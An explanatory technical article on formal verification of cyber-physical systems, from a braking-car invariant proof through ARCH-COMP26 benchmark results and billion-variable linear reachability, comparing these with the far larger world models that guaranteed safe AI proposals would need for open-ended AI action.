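# The gap in scale between verified cyber-physical models and world models for open-ended AI action

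## What it means to verify a model of the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property, such as never hitting the car in front. Engineers apply it to computer chips and programs. They also apply it to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process, such as a car's braking. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for extending this kind of proof to AI systems whose actions have physical, social and economic consequences. In both cases the proof is about a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, so it holds for the real system only as far as the model is accurate. The models engineers have verified so far are small. A model of everything a general-purpose AI system might affect would be far larger, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could build or check one.

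### A car that has to stop

In control engineering, the plant is the physical thing being controlled, and the controller is the software or device that steers it. The specification is the property that the two together must have. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on verification and program synthesis, lists three inputs to a verifier: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The verifier returns yes or no, sometimes with a proof. For a controller, the proof depends heavily on the environment model. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2020), this model closes the control loop by linking the controller's commands to their effects, and it makes explicit the assumptions under which the proof holds.

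Suppose a car is braking towards a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead. Its speed sensor is imprecise, so the engineers know only that the car is moving at between 19 and 21 m/s (roughly 70 to 75 km/h). The brakes slow the car by between 6 and 8 m/s every second, depending on load and tyres. The specification is that the car stops within 40 m.

Two numbers describe this car at any moment, its position x and its speed v. Together they are the car's state, and the number of values in the state is its dimension, here two. The plant model is a pair of equations: position changes at rate v, and speed changes at rate −b, where b is the braking. The model specifies which values b may take without assigning them probabilities, and the proof must cover every allowed value. This is called nondeterminism. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Maler, 2014) treats outside disturbances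 the same way, as a set of allowed values without probabilities.

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The worst case combines the highest speed with the weakest brakes, which gives 21²/(2·6) = 36.75 m. That is less than 40 m, so the car is safe.

The formula assumes steady braking, but a short extra argument covers braking that varies between 6 and 8 during the stop. The quantity v² + 12x changes at the rate 2v(6 − b), which is never positive while b is at least 6. It starts at 441 or less and cannot increase, so x can never exceed 441/12 = 36.75. A condition that holds at the start and that the motion cannot break is called an invariant, and finding one is much of the work of proving things about moving machines. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, gives a general version in which the car may brake at any time but may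 accelerate only when a test on its speed and distance permits. If v² ≤ 2b(m − x) at the start, the car never passes a stop point at m. The numbers above meet this condition, since 441 ≤ 480.

The slowest stop takes 3.5 seconds. A guarantee's horizon is the length of time over which it holds. The invariant argument has no time limit, but many automatic methods work only up to a horizon chosen in advance.

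### Sets of states, and why they may be too big

Testing could not have covered every case, because there are infinitely many combinations of speed and braking between the limits. A verifier must compute the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get into from its permitted starting states. One second into the stop, the car has travelled 15 to 18 m and is moving at 11 to 15 m/s. It comes to rest after 22.6 to 36.75 m. Maler compares the computation to running every possible simulation side by side, one time step at a time. If no state in the set violates the specification, the model is safe.

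Nobody can compute this set exactly for most interesting systems. Schupp, Nellen and Ábrahám (2017) note in *Divide and Conquer* that the problem is in general undecidable for hybrid automata, a standard model of machines that mix smooth motion with sudden switches, so no algorithm can answer every case. Most tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains everything the real system can do and usually more. If this larger set misses the obstacle, the real system does too.

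Over-approximation can prove that a system is safe but, as Schupp and colleagues point out, cannot prove that it is unsafe. Suppose a cautious engineer allows for braking as weak as 5 m/s². The worst-case stopping distance becomes 44.1 m and the check fails, although a car whose brakes never drop below 6 m/s² would have stopped in time. A model or method is sound if it leaves out no behaviour that the real system can show, so the engineer's wider model is still sound. However, widening the model too far makes the bound too loose to be useful. A guarantee that the car stops within a kilometre, for example, does not help when the gap is 40 m.

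### A correct proof about the wrong road

On ice, the same car can brake at only 2 m/s². It then needs 441/4, or about 110 m, to stop from 21 m/s, and about 90 m even from 19 m/s. The proof was correct, but its model did not include icy roads.

Braking at 2 m/s² is high for ice. According to *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996), an engineering report on winter braking tests, accident investigators typically assume a friction coefficient of 0.10, which means braking of about 1 m/s² and a stop of about 225 m. The test results varied widely, and according to the report, the literature does not define "ice surface" well. *ECE 101* (Lumetta and Roy Choudhury, 2022), an introductory engineering course, puts braking on ice at a ninth of its value on dry asphalt and braking on packed snow at about two ninths, so 2 m/s² is closer to the value for snow.

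A smaller omission than ice would also void the guarantee. The proof leaves 3.25 m to spare, which a car at 21 m/s covers in 0.15 seconds, so the guarantee no longer holds if the brakes engage a fifth of a second late. Platzer includes a maximum reaction time in the car model for this kind of reason.

A later survey, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019), illustrates the general point by observing that renaming the file for a verified bouncing-ball model from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving it again makes no car safer. Building the model right means that the controller works inside the model, while building the right model means that the model contains all the relevant real behaviour, which no proof done beforehand can establish. Platzer's partial remedy is a runtime monitor, a small verified program that compares measurements with the model and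 triggers a fallback when they disagree. On the icy road, a monitor would detect braking below 6 m/s² almost at once, but it could not shorten the stop because the only fallback is the brakes, which are already on.

The engineers could instead repair the model by lowering the braking limit to 2 m/s². The proof then holds only for speeds up to about 12.6 m/s, and the car has to drive that slowly on dry roads too. To avoid that, they would have to add a variable for the state of the road, and perhaps others for tyre wear, slope and load, so improving a model tends to make it larger.

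### Why size hurts

A direct way to compute with a state space is to divide it into cells and work out the answer for each. If each variable's range is divided into 100 intervals, every added variable multiplies the work by 100. The two-variable car needs 100² = 10⁴ cells, and a system with ten variables needs 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a leading method of this kind. In its most common use, it finds every state from which the worst possible disturbance can force a failure, whatever the controller does. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, called its direct application intractable in most cases because the computation required grows exponentially with dimension. Hardware and code have improved a great deal since. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a four-variable pursuit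 problem with 31 grid points per variable, nearly a million cells, in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. With 51 points per variable, or 6.8 million cells, the solution takes 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for their control loop. They write that the exponential scaling is unchanged and that they "only move the constants". At the speed of the second run, one pass over 10²⁰ cells would take about 100,000 years, and storing a four-byte number for each cell would take 400 exabytes.

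The grid count is therefore a barrier only to methods that use grids. The invariant v² + 12x covered every speed and braking strength at once, without any cells. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) takes this approach further by keeping the system's parameters as symbols within stated bounds, so that a single proof covers infinitely many variants of the design. The difficult parts are finding the invariant, which often takes someone who understands the machine, and settling the remaining algebra. Platzer notes that the worst-case computation required by general procedures for such algebra grows doubly exponentially as the formula's logical structure becomes more complex.

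Other tools track a geometric shape that encloses the reachable states. This works well for linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables and inputs, because moving the corners of a flat-sided shape moves the whole shape. Disturbances make it harder because they multiply the candidate corners at each step. The braking car has two extreme starting speeds and two extreme braking strengths, so a tool that kept every candidate corner over 35 steps of a tenth of a second would end up with 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. Simplifying the shape at each step limits the number of corners but lets errors accumulate. Maler describes a way to avoid both problems for linear systems, and a prototype that used it handled 200 variables.

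That advantage is lost when the equations are nonlinear, because the corners no longer determine the shape. A common remedy is to replace the curve with a straight line and add the largest gap between the two as a margin of error. This margin grows with the size of the initial set. For example, stopping distance is a nonlinear function of speed. With braking of 6 m/s², a straight line misses it by up to about 8 cm over the range from 19 to 21 m/s and by up to about 8 m over the range from 10 to 30 m/s, so a range ten times wider makes the error a hundred times larger. Cutting the range into small pieces restores the accuracy but requires the grid again, and Maler judged the fixed-grid version impractical beyond three dimensions. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, an annual comparison of verification tools, still describe the techniques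 as very sensitive to both nonlinearity and the size of the initial set.

Switching between modes adds to the computation needed for verification. A hybrid system combines continuous change with sudden switches between modes, as when a car's controller alternates between accelerating and braking. Different parts of the enclosing shape usually cross a switching threshold at different time steps, and each part can start a separate computation. Where several switches are possible, the number of cases can grow exponentially.

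Neural networks can approximate the answer in more dimensions than a grid can handle. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) test their method on a quadrotor with 13 state variables and an artificial system with 40. They warn that training samples are sparse in high dimensions, and that the resulting errors can cause an unsafe state to be labelled safe. They bias training towards caution to reduce such errors, but an approximation that still makes any of them is not sound.

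### From the plant to the world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the structure of the braking car example to AI. An AI system replaces the controller, and a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, replaces the plant and the road. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification relative to the world model and produces a certificate that others can audit. The guarantee can be an absolute proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

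Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification, and to over-approximate them where feasible. This requirement creates the problem of scale. Limiting the model to relevant effects makes the task much more manageable, since a specification about stopping within 40 m, for example, doesn't require modelling the weather in the next country. They stress that the model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the setting.

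Other specifications let the world model leave out much less. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust rule against a chatbot giving harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. The difficulty is greatest for open-ended action, meaning action whose kinds, settings and consequences are not fixed when the system is designed. The car's engineers overlooked ice, but it was a condition they could have listed in advance. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) warned that it may be impossible even to define all the variables of an AI system's environment, and that allowing for a very wide range of possible environments is likely to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice.

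Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two ways of handling ignorance. No one can model people both accurately and legibly, so for people they suggest nondeterminism, which means listing a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check them all, just as the car's proof covered every braking strength from 6 to 8. The guarantee would also account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound is about 97% for the braking car's 35 steps but less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 steps, so a useful guarantee over a long horizon needs a far more accurate model.

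How much larger than a verified plant model must such a world model be, and does its size decide whether the project can work? The car example is a reason for caution about using the number of variables, the obvious measure of size. The car's model had only two variables, yet it failed on ice because the range for one number was wrong. In the same example, a single inequality covered infinitely many cases, which no grid could have listed.

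## The largest systems verified so far

ARCH-COMP is a friendly annual competition in which developers of verification tools run them on an agreed set of problems and publish the times. The organisers issue one report for each class of system, and in 2026 all the reports were titled *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Geretti and colleagues cover nonlinear systems, and Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) cover linear ones. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) cover machines controlled by a neural network, and Bu, Kundu and colleagues (2026) cover systems with a great many modes but very simple motion in each.

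The table lists some of the larger problems that at least one tool solved, with the times of the fastest and slowest successful tools. Where a report gives separate times for continuous and step-by-step checking, the table uses the continuous times. The last row is an older result from outside the competition. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2019) analysed a system thousands of times larger than any that the 2026 tools solved.

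| System | Dimension | Dynamics | What is uncertain | Horizon | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 2 | Nonlinear, 2 modes | One starting population | 3.64 time units | 1.6–81 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | Nonlinear, 3 modes | Starting position and velocity, moment of aborting | 200 min | 37–141 s |
| Coupled oscillators | 5 | Nonlinear | Starting state, strength of coupling | 7 time units | 0.4–1,028 s |
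| Enzyme reactions | 7 | Nonlinear | Starting state | 20 time units | 0.9–1,820 s |
| Car in traffic | 10 | Nonlinear | Sensor errors, disturbances | One planned manoeuvre | 32–573 s |
| Quadrotor with neural controller | 12 | Nonlinear | Starting position and velocity | 5 s | 33–3,466 s |
| Power grid | 15, plus 27 algebraic variables | Nonlinear, with a fault | Starting state | 5 s | 299 s |
| Car powertrain | 51 | Linear, 3 modes | Starting state, along one line | 2 s | 0.009–227 s |
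| Clamped beam | 2,000 | Linear | Load, varying over time | 0.01 s | 68–869 s |
| Clock network | 13, with 4,194,304 modes | Near-constant rates | Clock drift | 30 mode switches | 0.1 s |
| Heated block (2026) | 125,000 | Linear | One temperature | 40 time units | 1,193 s |
| Heated block (2019) | 1,000,000,000 | Linear | One temperature | 20 time units | About 30 h |

These times make the tools look somewhat faster than they would be in practice, because the developers know most of the problems in advance and tune their settings to each one. Althoff and colleagues note that ordinary users rarely have the knowledge or time to do the same.

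### Nonlinear machines

The traffic problem resembles the braking car, with steering added. Five variables describe the car: its steering angle, heading, speed and two position coordinates. A controller keeps it near a planned path by comparing the measured state with the planned one. The plan adds five more variables, for a total of ten. Sensor errors and outside disturbances may take any value within fixed bounds. The tools must prove that the car avoids the road's edges and all obstacles, moving or stationary, and that the controller's commands stay within the limits on steering and acceleration. The proof covers one planned path in one traffic scenario, for the duration of that plan.

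JuliaReach finished in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and DynIbex in 573. JuliaReach solved a slightly easier problem, because it cannot represent disturbances that vary over time and treated each one as an unknown constant. The other three tools produced no valid result, for reasons that have little to do with the number of variables. Ariadne does not yet support control inputs that change in steps. PRoTECT accepts only polynomial equations, and a steered car's equations contain sines and cosines. KeYmaera X completed its proof, but the proof failed the final check because of a bug from a recent rewrite of the software.

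The largest nonlinear problem in the competition is a standard test model of a power grid. Fifteen of its variables follow differential equations, and algebraic equations tie another 27 to them. One node loses power for 0.03 seconds, and the goal is to show that the grid returns to its starting region within five seconds. Only CORA showed this, in 299 seconds, using a decomposition into two subsystems based on knowledge of the application. DynIbex covered only the first half-second.

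Smaller problems can take longer. Geretti and colleagues posed the seven-variable enzyme model with three sizes of starting region. When each variable could start up to 0.01 from its central value, DynIbex needed 12 seconds. At 0.05 it needed 29 seconds, and at 0.1 it needed 1,820 seconds, after its developers had cut the region into 64 pieces. JuliaReach took about a second in all three cases, so the difficulty lay partly in the method. Times also varied widely between tools on the coupled oscillators. JuliaReach verified them in 0.4 seconds, CORA needed 571 seconds and 13 separate pieces, and Ariadne did not finish in a reasonable time.

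Ariadne could not handle the switching in the spacecraft model, which has only four variables for position and velocity. The craft may abort its approach at any moment between minutes 120 and 150. Each possible abort time starts a new set of trajectories, and Ariadne cannot merge these sets.

Researchers outside the competition have handled more state variables. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) computes an over-approximation of the reachable states for six quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, over two seconds (100 steps of 0.02 seconds). Spring-like forces couple each quadrotor to the centre of the swarm, and the starting errors are 0.05 in each position and velocity. On the position variables, the computed set was on average 1.37 times as wide as the region that 100,000 sampled runs reached, so the bound is fairly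 tight. According to the paper, however, tightness in higher dimensions depends increasingly on the structure of the system.

Grid methods handle far smaller systems. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) obtains sound bounds for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability in five case studies, none with more than five dimensions. The comparison is not quite fair, because these methods give a verdict and a safety margin for every starting state, whereas the quadrotor computation follows one starting region under one controller. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* describes a way to handle larger systems if they can be split into weakly linked parts, each small enough for its own grid. Sampling scales more easily, but *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) reports that a finite number of samples gives only limited guarantees.

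### Linear systems

The largest verified linear systems have several orders of magnitude more dimensions than the largest nonlinear ones. The largest problem that the 2026 tools solved concerns heat spreading through a solid block. The model has one temperature variable for each point on a 50 × 50 × 50 mesh, which makes 125,000 variables. A small region starts at a single unknown temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, and the rest of the block starts at zero. The tools have to find how warm the centre can become. CORA did this in 1,193 seconds. The organisers also set a version with a million variables, but neither of the two competing tools has a result for it.

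Althoff and colleagues include one test that developers cannot prepare for. A program generates random linear systems on the competition server and places the unsafe states close to the edge of the reachable set, where a loose over-approximation would fail. The report describes the harder random problems as the main advance of the year. CORA solved them for up to 5,000 variables, and JuliaReach for up to 100.

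Linear problems with switching are much smaller. The car powertrain has 51 variables and three modes, which arise because gears briefly lose contact when the torque reverses. An electric brake model has four state variables and a clock, but it switches 1,001 times within a tenth of a second, once for each controller action.

### How a billion variables became manageable

Bak and colleagues studied the same heated block with 1,000 mesh points along each side. Their system is affine, meaning linear with a constant added (ẋ = Ax + b). Adding a variable that always equals 1 absorbs the constant and reduces the system to the form ẋ = Ax. Multiplying any starting state x(0) by the matrix exponential e^(At) then gives the state at time t. To check safety at that time, a solver for linear inequalities searches for a permitted starting state that the matrix sends to an unsafe one. If one exists, the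 solver returns it as a counterexample.

For a billion variables, this matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries and fill eight exabytes, but the heat problem needs very little of it. The specification covers only the temperature at the centre, so a single row matters. The starting state has one unknown, the temperature of the warm region, so the columns combine into one. This leaves a single number at each time, the factor that converts the starting temperature into the temperature at the centre. The centre peaks at 0.00877 when the region starts at its hottest, 1.1, so this factor never exceeds about 0.008.

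The next task is to find the factor without building the matrix. Each mesh point exchanges heat only with its immediate neighbours, so a row of A generally has seven nonzero entries instead of a billion. A matrix with so few nonzero entries is called sparse. This one fits in 56 GB, and multiplying a vector by it takes little compute.

Krylov methods only need to multiply A by vectors. They start from a vector v, such as the initial pattern of heat, and compute Av, A²v and so on. The first k of these vectors span a small subspace that contains the first k terms of the power series for e^(At)v, so it is a good place to look for an approximation. Within the subspace, a k × k matrix H approximates A. The computer evaluates e^(Ht) instead of e^(At) and converts the result back, using the same H for every time step. The billion-variable block needed k = 5,932. The subspace suits only the vector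 it started from, so engineers can't reuse H as a smaller model of the block for other questions.

Storing 5,932 vectors with a billion entries each would still take more than 40 terabytes. But the matrix A for heat flow is symmetric, so each new vector depends only on the previous two, in a procedure called the Lanczos iteration. This let Bak and colleagues extract the one number they needed from each vector and then delete the vector. The run covered 1,000 time steps and took 29 hours and 46 minutes on a rented machine with 40 processor cores and 160 GB of memory.

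The method degrades gradually when a problem has less of this structure. Another test used 2.7 million copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, each with eight uncertain starting values, and checked an average over all the copies. This system had 76 million variables, and the analysis took 79 minutes. Solving the linear inequalities became the slowest step because they now contained millions of unknowns.

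### What the billion-variable result leaves unproved

Bak and colleagues use the word "numerical" in their title because their method uses ordinary rounded arithmetic and aims for a chosen accuracy, here one part in a million. Validated methods instead carry guaranteed error limits through every arithmetic operation. A theorem bounds the error of the Krylov approximation, but the computer evaluates that bound in rounded arithmetic too, so the result is very accurate but not a proof in the strict sense. They judged that validated methods would be infeasible at this scale, because such methods are slower and their error limits tend to build up until they are useless.

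The check also covers the block only every 0.02 time units, so in principle the temperature could pass a limit and fall back between two checks. Such a brief excess is hard to imagine for slowly spreading heat, but it could happen in a vibrating structure. The usual remedy is to enlarge each computed set by the furthest the system can move within one step. Bak and colleagues expected this not to change the running time much, but the 2026 results suggest that the effect can be larger, at least for one tool. JuliaReach solved the 125,000-variable block in 3,180 seconds when it checked only at time steps, but it has no continuous-time result for the block beyond 1,000 variables.

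The billion variables come from approximating a continuous block with a mesh, and nearly all of them follow the same one-line rule, so they don't amount to a billion facts about the world. A finer mesh makes the approximation more accurate. The predicted peak at the centre is 0.0293 with 1,000 points, 0.01005 with a million and 0.00877 with a billion.

The result still appears to hold the record in December 2026. Recent work on linear systems has aimed at speed and at harder kinds of uncertainty. Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, verify linear systems in continuous time with inputs that may vary at every moment. Their algorithm uses the largest time step that still lets it prove safety. If a step is too coarse, it goes back and tries a smaller one, then lengthens the steps again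 when longer ones are enough. Each available step length is double the one before, so the algorithm computes the matrix exponential once and obtains the others by squaring. This saves computation, but the precision depends on the property being verified, so each new property requires a new run.

### Neural-network controllers

When a neural network controls a machine, the verifier must pass a whole set of states through the network at every control step. Any error in the resulting set of commands then feeds back into the motion. Sasaki and colleagues call the networks in their 12 problems fairly simple, and none has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers.

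The hardest system that any tool verified is a quadrotor with 12 state variables, which has to climb to a given height and stay there. Its starting position and velocity may each be off by 0.4 in every direction. CORA took 33 seconds to prove this, while CROWN-Reach took nearly an hour and had to divide the starting region into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach's result was inconclusive, although it succeeded when the starting errors were a hundred times smaller. Because six variables have starting errors, that smaller starting region has a trillionth of the volume.

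Two problems with four variables each have been harder to verify than the quadrotor. In one, a spacecraft must keep below a speed limit that depends on its distance from another craft. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit, but no tool has proved it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit, since the spacecraft's dynamics are simple. In the other, a controller balances a pole on a cart, acting every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. CORA verified it only when the starting range of every variable was cut to 40% of its intended size.

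The verification result can also depend on a modelling choice that looks minor. Most of the tools model the controller as reading its sensors at intervals and holding its command in between, while immrax models it as reacting continuously. One pendulum controller passes under the first assumption but fails under the second.

Progress in this category has been slow. The four tools verified essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, though JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them.

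### Counting discrete states

Computer scientists faced the problem of size earlier, in circuits and protocols with discrete states. Model checking explores every state such a system can reach. Listing the states one by one soon fails, as a grid does, because each on-off switch doubles the number of possible states.

Symbolic methods store a set of states as a formula instead of a list. A system with 100 switches has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Half of these have an even number of switches on, and a diagram with 199 nodes represents that set exactly, because going through the switches in order only requires remembering whether the count so far is odd or even. A symbolic checker computes the successors of the whole set in one operation. It repeats this until no new states appear, and the result then holds for unlimited time. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond* (Burch, Clarke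 and colleagues, 1990) gives its state count in the title, and within a few years refinements of the method had passed 10¹²⁰. The number of states is a poor measure of difficulty. Adding a hundred switches that do nothing multiplies it by about 10³⁰ without making the problem harder. Some sets also have no compact diagram, which makes the method fail on some systems with far fewer states.

Hybrid systems combine discrete and continuous state. The clock network in the table is a protocol that synchronizes the clocks of several devices. It has 11 components with four modes each, which gives 4¹¹ = 4,194,304 combinations, and 13 continuous variables. The tool BACH checked it in a tenth of a second. Bu and colleagues explain that BACH picks one sequence of modes at a time and uses linear inequalities to test whether the clocks could follow it. When a sequence is impossible, BACH identifies the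 part that caused the failure and skips every other sequence containing that part.

This kind of check is bounded, covering only the first 30 mode switches. Sometimes a separate argument extends the result to all later switches. For example, one of the competition's problems models departure times on part of the Dutch railway network, with 21 variables. After 26 rounds of departures, the differences between these times repeat every five rounds, so checking the first 30 rounds covers all later ones.

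### Proofs without a time limit

Theorem provers work with invariants like the one for the braking car, so they can cover unlimited time and very large starting regions. In the predator-prey problem, for example, the equations are ẋ = 3x − 3xy and ẏ = xy − y, where x is the prey and y the predators. The quantity x + 3y − ln x − 3 ln y has a rate of change of exactly zero, so it stays constant. KeYmaera X took 1.7 seconds to prove an equivalent statement for all positive starting populations and for all time. The other tools followed a narrow range of populations through one cycle, but they also determined how often the populations cross a given boundary, which this proof does not. KeYmaera X can express part of this crossing problem as a formula, but its algebra software cannot yet handle the formula.

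PRoTECT searches for a related kind of argument called a barrier certificate. In its simplest form, this is a function that is at most zero on the starting region, is positive on every unsafe state and never increases as the system moves, so a system that starts in that region can never reach an unsafe state. PRoTECT found such certificates for the enzyme model in 4.4 seconds. They prove safety for unlimited time, although the problem covered only 20 time units.

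KeYmaera X had no suitable invariant for the same enzyme model, so it certified an approximate solution instead, using 23 million proof steps to cover a tenth of a time unit. For the power grid, Geretti and colleagues report that the number of variables is a challenge for KeYmaera X's algebra software, and that people will probably have to do some of the algebra by hand. EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) describes three modes in the competition's separate category for theorem provers: the prover works alone, receives hints, or only checks a proof that a person has scripted.

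### Aircraft collision avoidance

Verification has also been applied to equipment meant for everyday use, including ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tell them to climb or descend. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) uses a theorem prover to establish in which encounters each piece of advice is safe, for a model of two aircraft that fly according to stated assumptions. It then compares these results with the advice of the version under development at the time and finds cases where the two conflict. The proof gave the designers a standard for testing the real system but did not certify the system as a whole.

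The 2026 competition includes a simplified system related to this one, in which nine small neural networks choose the advice. The other aircraft flies level, about 130 feet below, and the two will be close horizontally in 25 seconds. The tools must show that the vertical gap stays above 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps. Sasaki and colleagues allow a tool to assume one fixed pattern of pilot response instead of covering every pattern. With an intermediate response, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the networks for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. With the least favourable response, only the slowest descent passed.

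After ten seconds, the aircraft are still 15 seconds from being close horizontally, so a violation in this test is not a collision, and a pass does not show what happens when the aircraft meet. Some verified software, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, is more widely used, but its proofs concern program code rather than the motion of a machine.

### Why no single number measures size

Dimension is a poor predictor of computing time. On the random linear systems, CORA needed 37 seconds for 100 variables and 27 seconds for 5,000, because it uses a different algorithm for the larger system. Other properties of a problem matter at least as much as dimension, as shown by several pairs of results that differ in only one property.

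The clamped beam is a bar with a load, uncertain by 1%, pulling on its free end. JuliaReach verifies the 2,000-variable version in 3.7 seconds if the load is an unknown constant, but takes 869 seconds if the load may vary over time within the same limits. Uncertainty about when a system switches modes also slows verification. On a linear version of the spacecraft rendezvous, CORA takes 11 seconds if the craft aborts at exactly minute 120, and 239 seconds if it may abort at any time in the first four hours. JuliaReach solves the first case and has no result for the second.

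The way a controller is trained also affects how long verification takes. Sasaki and colleagues include a robot with four variables that has to drive round an obstacle, and they provide two controllers for it. CORA takes 412 seconds to verify the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Engineers can therefore make a system easier to verify without removing variables.

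Verifying a longer horizon usually takes more computation, but it can take no extra if the system settles down. CORA proved that three vehicles driving in a platoon keep their distance indefinitely, even if they repeatedly lose contact with each other. It computed the reachable set up to second 50, enlarged it by 1% and checked that the vehicles' later states came back inside it, so the same argument can be repeated for all later times.

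Each system in the table that is large in one respect is small or simple in others. The billion-variable block has linear dynamics, no switching, no outside inputs and one uncertain number. The clock network has four million modes, but its variables change at nearly constant rates and the check stops after 30 switches. The power grid has complicated nonlinear dynamics, but its horizon is only five seconds. No system in the table is large in several of these respects at once, as a world model for open-ended action would probably need to be.

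## What a model of open-ended action would have to cover

Nobody has built a world model for open-ended action, so its size can only be estimated. The best guide is the models scientists already run of the things such action could affect, including the atmosphere, living cells, epidemics and whole populations. These models make predictions, and nobody has verified any of the ones below. To make a prediction, a program computes one future from one estimate of the present, or a few dozen futures from slightly different estimates. A verifier has to cover every starting state and disturbance the model allows. For any method that works by simulation, a proof therefore takes at least as much computation as a single run.

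### The atmosphere

Weather forecasters run very large models every day. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, counts 452 billion values in its operational forecast, up from fewer than a million in its early models. The total covers 51 runs that start from slightly different estimates of the current weather, so each run has about 8.9 billion. According to DKRZ's *IFS*, a guide to the model's data, the grid has 6,599,680 columns about 9 km apart, each divided into 137 levels. That makes 904 million points, each with about ten values for quantities such as temperature, wind and moisture.

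Research models are larger still. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land, vegetation and carbon cycle together on a 1.25 km grid. The model has 790 billion values, none of which describes a person. On 20,480 graphics processors (GPUs), it runs 145.7 times faster than real time, so a simulated year takes two and a half days, or about 1.2 million GPU-hours. ECMWF has used grids as fine as 0.7 km for the atmosphere, with more than 1.4 trillion values.

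Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of columns and requires time steps half as long, so the amount of computation rises about eightfold. Klocke and colleagues use this cubic scaling to compare models of different resolution. At that rate, a grid with 10 m spacing, roughly the width of a street, would need about two million times as much computation as theirs.

Even at this size, ECMWF's temperature forecasts stay useful for only somewhat more than a week. ECMWF calls a forecast useful if it scores at least 25% on a scale where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than long-term averages. The 51 runs show how uncertain a forecast is, but they are a sample, not an over-approximation, so the real weather can fall outside all of them. More detail doesn't always improve predictions. ECMWF reports that relatively simple statistical models still beat detailed physical ones at predicting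 how heat and moisture leave the land surface, especially in extreme conditions.

### From one cell to a body

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have used cell biology to argue that a sufficient world model is out of reach. One example is a specification that a DNA synthesiser never produces anything harmful to people. They argue that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to a person is to simulate a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered one very simple bacterium for 20 minutes.

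A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and three years contain about 79,000 periods of 20 minutes. Multiplying the two, simulating the body for three years would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ times as much simulation as the bacterium.

*Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations of eight cells of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with an artificially reduced genome of 493 genes. The model follows 7,765 kinds of molecule through more than 7,200 reactions. It does not track atoms, although critics have described the simulated cell as having two billion of them. Each cell took 8 to 10 hours on a GPU. The 20-minute limit applied only to this three-dimensional version. Another version, which needs less computation because it treats the cell as a well-stirred mixture, simulated 207 cells for a full life cycle of about 100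 minutes. Of these, 174 stayed healthy and the rest ran out of a molecule they needed to process sugar.

The same group has since simulated the full cell cycle in three dimensions, including growth, DNA replication and division (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026, *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*). *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that the simulated cycle ended on average within two minutes of the real one, which takes 105 minutes. The match is impressive but not an entirely independent test, because the team repeatedly used experimental results to refine the model. According to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), 50 runs took 15,000 GPU-hours, or about 300 for each cell.

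With this model as the unit, the multiplier for a body over three years falls to 5.4 × 10¹⁷, because each run covers about five times as much of the cell's life. The total computation still rises, because the fuller model takes roughly six times as many GPU-hours per simulated minute. The body would need about 1.6 × 10²⁰ GPU-hours, or nearly two billion years on ten million GPUs. If the GPU-hours needed halved every two years, it would take about 60 years to reduce the run to one year on the same number of machines.

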